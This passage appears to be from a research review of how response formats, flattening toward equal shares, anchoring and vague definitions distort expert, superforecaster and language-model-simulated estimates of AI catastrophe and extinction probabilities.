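The experts did this once for a scenario with no additional efforts to reduce AI risks ("business as usual") and once for a scenario with practical, cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations"). Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the second scenario short because they worried that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would act as anchors. With so little detail, however, different experts may have imagined different policies.

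The survey ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's answers and anonymous comments. The survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved effort but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged. If many people had flattened their first answers, the histograms would have made those answers look normal.

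The equal share for catastrophe is 20%. These are the panel's averages for the five risks that it rated most severe under business as usual:

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
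| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The top figures are very close to 20%, but that doesn't prove they are flattened. An average near 20% could come from every expert answering about 20%, or from some answering 2% and others 60%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe, which fits the second explanation better. Their data are public, so one could check by counting how many experts put 20 points on every level.

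With pragmatic mitigations, the highest averages were about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. All these figures are below the equal share, so any flattening would have raised them.

The boundaries between the levels also matter. In an early version of the survey, catastrophic financial loss started at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised this to $100 billion after six experts tested the survey, because some AI risks may already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change made catastrophe much rarer, but someone who simply split probability equally among the levels would have given it 20% in both versions. Severe losses still stop at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any level.

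Financial loss is only one of ten kinds of harm in the definitions. Catastrophe can also mean more than a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy. An expert who thinks about each of these separately may use a more detailed partition than the five boxes on the screen.

Several of the 24 risks are also not incidents in the sense used here. A cyberattack with a million victims would be recognisable, but it is less clear what event would show that "power centralisation" had reached a catastrophic level. People will have to agree on what counts before they can score estimates of such risks in 2030.

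The published methods don't describe any probability training or calibration questions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panelists are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy. They chose specialists because comparing 24 technical risks requires knowledge that most forecasters lack.

### Forecasters and probability bands

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked both subject experts and superforecasters about extreme risks. Its best-known study is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, published in 2023. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament estimate of about a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, and estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for catastrophes by 2030.

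These questions ask for the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, so they have two possible outcomes and an ignorance prior of 1/2. If the same person answers for several dates, the dates divide the future into more than two outcomes. A catastrophe in the tournament also meant about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study, so comparing the two sets of figures can't measure the effect of the format.

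In the linear form, answers this low are possible only if there is little flattening. An answer of 0.35% to a yes/no question means α can be at most 0.007. In the odds form, with α at 0.1, the same answer would correspond to an underlying probability of about 0.19%.

Superforecasters have predicted other events well, but it is unclear whether this skill carries over to AI incidents. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work, and concluded that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration. This problem is worse for forecasts of rare AI catastrophes, because even a forecaster whose probabilities are badly flattened will seldom be proved wrong.

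A third approach uses probability bands instead of exact probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) in which assessors work through the ways an AI system could cause harm and then place each risk in a band. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the bands span orders of magnitude. Suppose they are below 0.01%, 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and above 10%. An assessor who knows nothing and picks the middle band would say 0.1% to 1%, but might say 50% if given a yes/no question. For an event with a real probability of 5%, a pull toward the middle would therefore lower the estimate when using bands and raise it when answering the yes/no question.

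### What is known about lab staff

AI company staff may know things about their systems that outsiders don't, but they are nearly absent from these studies. Nine of Saeri and colleagues' experts, or 4% of those who named their type of employer, worked at a frontier AI company (one that develops the most advanced systems). The published results combine all the experts, with no separate figure for these nine. Murray and colleagues describe their panel only as cybersecurity experts.

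Figures are lacking partly because company safety rules have mostly not required them. Murray and colleagues explain that companies typically test whether a system has passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack, and add safeguards if it has. This produces a yes/no judgement about what the system can do, without the probability of harm needed to calculate a flattening weight.

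A vote among staff wouldn't show how likely each person thinks an incident is. Suppose a company asks 20 engineers whether a new AI agent will cause a reportable data loss within a year. If each of them thinks there is a 30% chance, all 20 will answer "no". If two are nearly certain that it will happen and the rest are nearly certain that it won't, 10% will answer "yes".

Companies may also be reluctant to publish such estimates. Sarma and colleagues say that companies could hesitate to share a related measure, how much AI systems are automating AI research, because of competition and possible trouble with regulators or the public. The same concerns would apply to an internal estimate that a product has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. It therefore remains unclear whether lab staff flatten their estimates more or less than outside experts do.

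### Panels simulated by language models

Since expert panels are slow and expensive, researchers have begun to simulate them. Murray and colleagues gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 detailed descriptions of five cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each one. They used a single round because a second had made little difference in early trials. One human expert reviewed the results.

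The instructions for such a panel can affect flattening. The prompt in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* includes the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident." This could lead a model to choose less extreme probabilities even if it was not overconfident. The prompt also has the model compare its answer with the baseline, as a ratio and a difference, which may keep the answer close to it.

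For the ransomware scenario, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70% lower. Agreement with the experts is not evidence of accuracy, because if the human answers were flattened, a simulated panel that matched them would be flattened too.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels against known answers. They took published results for AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked five simulated experts to predict it from the others. The two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. The average of the other agents' results would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

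Errors this small make strong flattening unlikely on these tasks. With α at 0.4 in the linear form, a success rate of 5% would have become 23%. But the models had access to the results of similar agents, and no such results exist for a new kind of AI incident. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the predictions became useless on two of the three sets. The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

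Five simulated experts are also much less independent than five people. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by 0.5 points after they saw a summary of the group's answers. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Agreement in a simulated panel after discussion may therefore reflect little more than one model's judgement repeated five times, and averaging the answers wouldn't remove any bias the model has.

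### Do the models anchor?

One of Lorenz and Fritz's results shows how strongly a number in the briefing can affect an estimate. The briefing for the ransomware study said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts on each model started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who paid nothing, so their estimates were below the baseline. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. The low estimates came more from misreading the question than from adjusting too little, although the result looks like anchoring.

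Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested anchoring directly. The main experiment used 50 factual questions and gave models a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt described the number either as the output of a random generator or as coming from a reliable source. Jhang measured the effect with

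anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means the estimates move as far as the anchors do. If the true answer is 1,000, the anchors are 1,500 and about 667. A model that answers 1,050 after the high anchor and 950 after the low one has an index of about 0.12. Following a reliable source somewhat is sensible, so a high index for the random number is the clearest sign of bias.

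Jhang mainly tested whether asking models for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce anchoring and four other biases. Across six model set-ups and 45 preregistered tests, 11 effects were in the predicted direction. Only one exceeded the minimum size that Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it didn't concern anchoring. In a later experiment, asking models to attach weights to their estimates increased their average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points, so spreading belief over several candidate answers doesn't always help.

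Jhang reports mixed results from earlier studies. Two found less anchoring in models that reason step by step before answering, while a third found that stronger GPT models still anchored even when told to ignore the number. The anchoring tests all used supplied anchors, so they don't show whether a language model also drifts toward equal shares when a question lists more possibilities.

### The formats side by side

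The ignorance priors below apply if respondents divided the possible outcomes into the categories on the form. Respondents who also saw a baseline figure may have started from that figure instead.

| Procedure | Respondents | Question type | Listed possibilities | Implied ignorance prior | Training or calibration check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA panel, attack steps (Murray and colleagues) | 9 cybersecurity experts | Best guess, range and confidence | 2 | 1/2 | The method includes forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises |
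| IDEA panel, quantities (same study) | Same | Same, for attackers, attempts or damage | No list | None | Same |
| Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | 272 AI risk experts, 34 to 163 per risk | 100 points spread over levels of harm | 5 | 1/5 | None described |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Subject experts and superforecasters | Probability of an event by a set date | 2 | 1/2 | Superforecasters have records on other questions |
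| Company capability thresholds | AI companies | Yes/no judgement about a capability | 2 | None, as nobody states a probability | Not applicable |
| Simulated panel (Murray and colleagues) | 5 personas on one language model | Probability, range and confidence | 2 | 1/2 | Warning about overconfidence, and review by one human expert |
| Simulated panels (Lorenz and Fritz) | 5 personas on each of five language models | Predicted success rate and range | 2 | 1/2 | Comparison with known results on three sets of tasks |

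## Do answers about AI risk change with the response format?

The panels and surveys described so far differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the response format. A better test is to ask comparable people much the same question about AI risk in different ways. In studies that did something like this, the answers often changed, once by a factor of more than half a million. Flattening toward equal shares explains few of these changes on its own.

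### Percentages or "1 in X"

The largest change appeared in a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first read ten examples, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The median for any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, and the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

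Both versions of the question have two possible outcomes, so the ignorance prior is 1/2 in each and can't explain the gap on its own. If people really believed the probability was 1 in 30 million, an α of only 0.04 in the linear form would turn that into 2% (the odds form would need 0.77). But α would then have to be almost zero when the same people answered in the other format.

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and either could have lowered the answers. The examples give people something to compare the risk with, so anyone who thinks AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than a given baby is to become president has to pick a number above 10 million. The format could matter because people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports. Someone expressing the same level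 of worry might therefore choose a smaller chance when writing it as 1 in X, though this seems unlikely to account for a factor of 600,000. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test each format with and without the rare examples and assign people to the versions at random, which the institute didn't do.

It is unclear how far this applies to experts. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), an employee writing in a personal capacity expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If the other format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 100, the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction from AI would become 0.03%.

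Katja Grace runs a series of surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more, and she doubts that the result undermines them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the surveys, she argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out flattening, since the linear form with α at 0.1 turns a probability of almost zero into 5%. She also points out that many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and they can't all have meant tiny numbers. Flattening doesn't imply that they did, since with the same α a stated 10% would correspond to an underlying 5.6%, and 50% would still be 50%.

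Her strongest evidence is that researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median answer as everyone else, while those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or slightly higher answers. If knowledge reduces flattening, as it did in the experiments on other topics, the second group should have given lower answers. But people who worry about AI probably also think about it more, which could hide such a drop.

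Answers in words can also differ from answers in numbers. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* describes an earlier survey in which an estimated 66% of adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". When a later survey asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the median was 15% and the mean 26%. In the linear form, an α of 0.3 would turn a judgement of almost zero into a reported 15%. However, the two surveys asked different people, and some people may call a 5% chance "not at all likely".

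### Three wordings and a misleading median

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, the research project behind Grace's surveys, questioned researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The latest round had 1,580 participants, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The comparisons here come from the 2023 round of 2,778 researchers, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

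Everyone in that round divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people: extremely good, on balance good, roughly neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Near the end of the survey, each person also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The survey software chose the wording at random.

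| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Equal share | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad effect, as one of five | 2,704 | 20% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 1,321 | 50% | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar because people can't control AI | 661 | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 50% | 5% | 41% |

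Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Flattening doesn't explain this, because all three extinction questions have the same equal share, 50%, and pulling two probabilities toward it by the same weight doesn't change which is higher.

Rounding is a better explanation. Many people answer either 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change. The share who gave at least 10% differs by four points between the two wordings, and a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in eleven. The 100-year limit left the median at 5% but lowered the share giving at least 10% from 47% to 41%, which is less likely to be chance (p is about 0.01). The limit therefore probably had a real effect that the medians don't show,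 while the difference between the two wordings may be chance.

### One outcome in five, or a question of its own

The comparison closest to a partition test in these surveys is between the five-way question and the general extinction question. The mean probability of an extremely bad effect was 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for extinction or something similar. The equal share rises from 20% to 50% between the two questions, so flattening predicts a higher mean for the second. Dividing the 7.2-point gap in means by the 30-point gap in equal shares gives an α of 0.24 in the linear form.

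That weight can't apply to everyone. With α at 0.24, nobody could answer a yes/no question with less than 12%, but 53% of the researchers gave less than 10%. A mixture of two groups would fit better. If 24% of the researchers split their probability equally both times, answering 20% and then 50%, and the rest gave the same answer to both questions, the means would differ by 7.2 points. One could check this by counting how many people put 20% on all five effects and then answered 50% to the later question.

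The medians were the same, at 5%, which suggests that the typical researcher flattened little or not at all. But rounding could hide a small amount of flattening. With α at 0.05, someone who says 5% to the yes/no question should say 3.5% to the five-way one, but will say 5% both times if they round to the nearest 5%.

Explanations other than equal shares are also possible. The question's meaning changed, because some researchers may regard permanent disempowerment as "on balance bad" and not "extremely bad". Everyone also received the questions in the same order, so they had already answered others about AI's future before the extinction question. And the mean for "extremely bad" had fallen from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although the wording and number of options hadn't changed. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that a similar question in a survey by Zhang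 and colleagues gave a median of 2%, compared with AI Impacts' 5%. Both surveys offered five outcomes, so equal shares can't account for the difference.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

In the same surveys, AI Impacts asked a random half of respondents how likely AI was to reach a milestone within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. It asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, describes the two framings as logically equivalent apart from the points they sample, yet the wording affected the answers to every prediction question. In 2023, respondents given the years put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at every task within 34 years, while those given the probabilities put a 50% chance on it within 17 years.

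A supplied anchor is a more plausible explanation for this gap than flattening, since being asked about 50 years may make a long wait seem more reasonable. Flattening pulls answers toward 50%, so it would leave a probability of 50% unchanged. Respondents might also have seen the three dates as dividing the future into four periods, and equal shares of 25% would put 50% within 20 years. But if they expected the milestone in 17 years, this would have moved their answers toward 20, well short of 34.

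Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to do all occupations by 2116. AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, but the questions differed by more than one word. Those asked about occupations had first made predictions for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. The examples and the change of meaning both seem likelier causes than flattening, because the number of possibilities was the same.

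Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, slightly less than the 17-year gap in 2023. Respondents could likewise give incompatible answers about an AI incident when asked "How likely is this within ten years?" and "When will it become 10% likely?"

### Does 50% mean "no idea"?

Some people may answer 50% to mean that they don't know, as Obama did in the example from Enke and Graeber. On a yes/no question, this answer looks the same as complete flattening, although the person may not mean it as a probability.

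Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a March 2026 talk at Harvard University where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. They adapted the general extinction question from AI Impacts but offered seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", with 40–60% labelled "roughly a coin flip". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in that middle range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, was 50.5%, and 57% of the audience chose 40% or more.

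If everyone had picked one of the seven ranges at random, the expected mean would have been 50%, with 57% choosing 40% or more. The results closely match these figures, but that doesn't prove people were guessing, because an audience with strong and opposing views could produce the same results. The respondents had chosen to attend the talk, and the question told them to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Both could have raised their answers well above the AI researchers' median of 5%. The ranges also hide large differences between low estimates. Someone who believes 4% and someone who believes one in a million would both choose "under 5%", which counts as 2.5% in the mean.

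Kestin and Soares also asked how confident people were in their answers, on a scale from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view". If "coin flip" meant "no idea", the people who chose it should have been the least confident. After the talk, people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. This would fit with some having started at 50% for lack of an opinion, but a persuasive talk could also have raised both the estimates and the confidence of people who had meant 50% literally.

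Explaining the scale doesn't necessarily stop respondents from answering 50% when they don't know. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. A respondent who knows nothing about the event may still choose 50%, because neither outcome seems more likely to them.

### What a partition test would have to compare

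No published study appears to have varied only how an AI risk question divides the possible outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a question that would almost suit such a test. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match. The average predictions were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

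A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, and that the lack of a slower one may have anchored the answers. One of the institute's researchers replied that "best matching" also covers slower futures and that the panel would include tests of framing.

The predictions are shares of a future vote, which will be spread out if the panelists disagree. A fairly even prediction could therefore be correct, so it isn't evidence of flattening. The institute could still test for partition dependence by giving half of the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress. Some of the vote for "slow" would move there, but the predicted share for "rapid" should stay the same, since "rapid" is still the best match for a future of rapid progress. Flattening would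 lower that share, because an equal split would give each scenario a quarter instead of a third.

Researchers could randomly divide experts into two groups and ask both about an AI incident, such as a reportable data loss in the next year. One group would split 100% between a reportable loss and no reportable loss, and the other would split it over the five outcomes used earlier, from no failure to a reportable loss. The event, period, percentage scale and any examples would have to be identical. Both groups would also need to read all five outcomes before answering, because otherwise the longer list would remind only one group of outcomes it might have overlooked. Such reminders matter for AI because few people think of it unprompted. Rethink Priorities reports an earlier study in which only about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI when asked an open question about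 threats.

With an underlying probability of 1% and an α of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the two groups would average 5.9% and 2.9% under the linear form. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the researchers would need about 175 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Under the odds form, the gap would be only about 0.2 points, and a panel of this size would almost certainly miss it. Finding no difference would therefore be good evidence against linear flattening of that size, but would provide little evidence about the odds form.

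## How large could the error be, and when would it change a decision?

Nobody has measured flattening weights for estimates of rare AI incidents, so an analyst can only calculate the error for a range of weights. The table covers weights from 0.05 to 0.5, which include most of those from the wording experiments and the security games.

| Underlying probability | α | Yes/no, linear | Yes/no, odds | Five possibilities, linear | Five possibilities, odds |
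|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 2.6% | 0.14% | 1.1% | 0.13% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 5.1% | 0.20% | 2.1% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 10.1% | 0.40% | 4.1% | 0.30% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 25.1% | 3.1% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 3.5% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 5.9% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 10.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 25.5% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 12.0% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
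| 10% | 0.1 | 14.0% | 12.2% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 18.0% | 14.7% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 30.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 48.5% | 48.3% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 47.0% | 46.5% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 44.0% | 43.1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 35.0% | 33.3% |

For a 10% event, the choice of weight α affects the answer more than the choice of formula does. On a yes/no question, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the linear formula's answer from 14% to 30%, while switching to the odds form at α = 0.1 lowers it only from 14% to 12.2%.

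For a 0.1% event, the choice of formula matters more. With α at 0.1, the linear form gives 5.1%, about 25 times the 0.2% given by the odds form. Even with α at 0.5, the odds form gives only 3.1%, less than the linear form gives with α at 0.1.

The linear form also makes rare events look almost equally likely. An event with a probability of 1% is ten times as likely as one with 0.1%, but with α at 0.1 the answers would be 5.9% and 5.1%. In the odds form, the first answer would still be about eight times the second.

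### Answers below the floor

In the linear form, a stated probability can't be lower than α/*n*, so a judge who states a probability *q* for one of *n* possibilities can't have an α above *n* × *q*.

Forecasters often give answers low enough to make this a strict limit. Hadshar reports the medians from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians for a similar question the institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in May and June 2026. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in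 damage.

| Event | Judges | Median answer | Highest possible α, linear form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI by 2030 | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.000002 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.0002 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 0.007 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030, if AI progress is slow | Expert panel, 2026 | 0.08% | 0.0016 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030, if AI progress is rapid | Expert panel, 2026 | 1% | 0.02 |
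| Human-caused outbreak in 2028 | 77 forecasters | 0.3% | 0.006 |

Each limit applies to at least half of its group, because at least half gave the median answer or a lower one. A quarter of the forecasters in the outbreak study answered 0.005% or less, so their α is at most 0.0001.

These limits assume that the judges were thinking of two possibilities. A judge who had more possibilities in mind would have a smaller equal share and could have a larger α. But a judge with an α of 0.1 would need to have at least 1,000 possibilities in mind to answer 0.01%.

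No single linear weight can therefore describe all judges and questions. The wording experiments gave weights of up to about 0.5 for ordinary people judging mid-range probabilities, and most of those weights are impossible for most of these forecasters. The forecasters may flatten less, or everyone may flatten less when the evidence points to a very low probability. The linear form may also be wrong for rare events.

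The odds form allows answers arbitrarily close to zero, so low answers can't rule it out, but they do make a large weight α hard to believe. If a superforecaster says 0.0001%, the underlying probability is about 1 in 4.6 million with α at 0.1, but would be 1 in a trillion with α at 0.5.

### What happens to a panel's median and mean

If every member of a panel flattens with the same linear weight, the formula applies to both the panel's median and its mean. With α at 0.1 on a yes/no question, a panel whose underlying probabilities have a median of 1% and a mean of 3% would report a median of 5.9% and a mean of 7.7%. In the odds form, the formula still applies to the median but only approximately to the mean.

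A few flat answers can raise the mean well above the median. Suppose 18 of 20 experts say that a reportable data loss has a 1% chance, and the other two say 50% because they have no idea. The median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. The linear form also gives 5.9% for a 1% event with α at 0.1, although nobody on the panel gave equal shares a tenth of the weight. Correcting each expert's answer for an α of 0.1 would give the 18 an impossible negative probability and leave the other two at 50%.

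A mean can be especially misleading when most answers are very low. If one of the 77 forecasters in the outbreak study had answered 50%, that answer alone would have contributed about 0.65 percentage points to the mean, more than twice the group's median of 0.3%.

A few extreme estimates barely move the median, even when they come from experts who know something the others don't. If the two experts who said 50% had watched the AI agent leak data in a test, the mean of 5.9% would be the better guide.

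### Forecasters and specialists disagree by more

We can assess the size of a flattening error by comparing it with the disagreement between groups of judges. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave much higher probabilities than superforecasters. The table shows the weights that would turn the superforecasters' medians into the experts' if the superforecasters were right and flattening were the only difference. The weights are calculated from Hadshar's medians.

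| Risk from AI | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | α needed, linear | α needed, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.007 | 0.39 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.0004 | 0.38 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
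| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

The linear weight would have to change about 500-fold from one question to another, whereas the odds weight stays between 0.38 and 0.48. This favours the odds form as a description of how the two groups differ. It isn't evidence that the experts flattened their answers, because the superforecasters may have been too confident, or the experts may have known more or already been more worried about AI.

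The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their track records don't settle the matter.

With α at 0.1, the odds form would turn 0.01% into 0.025%, an error of a factor of 2.5, while the two groups differed by a factor of 35 on the same question. For a rare event, the choice of whom to ask can therefore matter far more than a modest amount of flattening. The gap was wider in a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 participants. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. But the institute had picked the participants because they disagreed about AI, so they don't represent experts and forecasters in general.

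Experts and superforecasters have nearly agreed on several recent questions about more likely events. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists.

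This doesn't mean that the gap on rare catastrophes has closed, since two groups can't differ by a factor of 35 when both answers are above 50%. Flattening is also a small problem in this range. With α at 0.1, the linear form would turn 70% into 68%, a change of two points, while the two groups' answers on the harm question differ by eight points.

### Vague definitions and mistaken beliefs

An unclear definition can easily change an estimate more than flattening does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the expert panel put 62% on an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only 2% on an AI catastrophe by the same date. If experts were asked about "a serious AI incident" without being told how serious, one might answer 62% and another 2% even if they agreed on the probability of both events.

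The word "caused" is also open to interpretation. Some of the panel's forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated nuclear war and similar dangers as separate. But clearer definitions won't remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

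Judges can also be wrong about the facts. Before giving their outbreak estimates, the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues predicted the results of a trial in which 153 laboratory novices attempted tasks involved in making a virus. Some novices had AI models and the internet, and others had only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of the others to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

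Flattening could account for the second error, since a linear weight of about 0.12 turns 6.6% into 12%. But the same weight would turn 5.2% into only 11%, so most of the error for the group with AI came from a mistaken belief about how much the models of mid-2025 would help.

An earlier study found an error that may have pushed the estimate down. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. The same experts gave a median of 1.5% when asked to assume that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems. Most thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Taken at face value, their answers imply that the 0.3% was up to five times too low. By comparison,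 an α of 0.1 in the odds form would raise 0.3% to about 0.5%.

Estimates of damage may be less certain than estimates of probability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the experts on its ransomware panel differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than on the probability of each step. The researchers note that this could partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. Either way, an analyst who multiplies probability by damage may gain more from better damage estimates than from correcting slight flattening in the probabilities.

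### Missing pathways push the other way

Flattening usually makes a rare incident look too likely, but leaving out some of the ways it could happen makes it look too unlikely. Jackson and colleagues explain that classical risk assessment, developed for nuclear plants and aircraft, assumes that analysts can identify most failures in advance. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings where this isn't possible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends that analysts select a representative set of scenarios, since they can't model every one.

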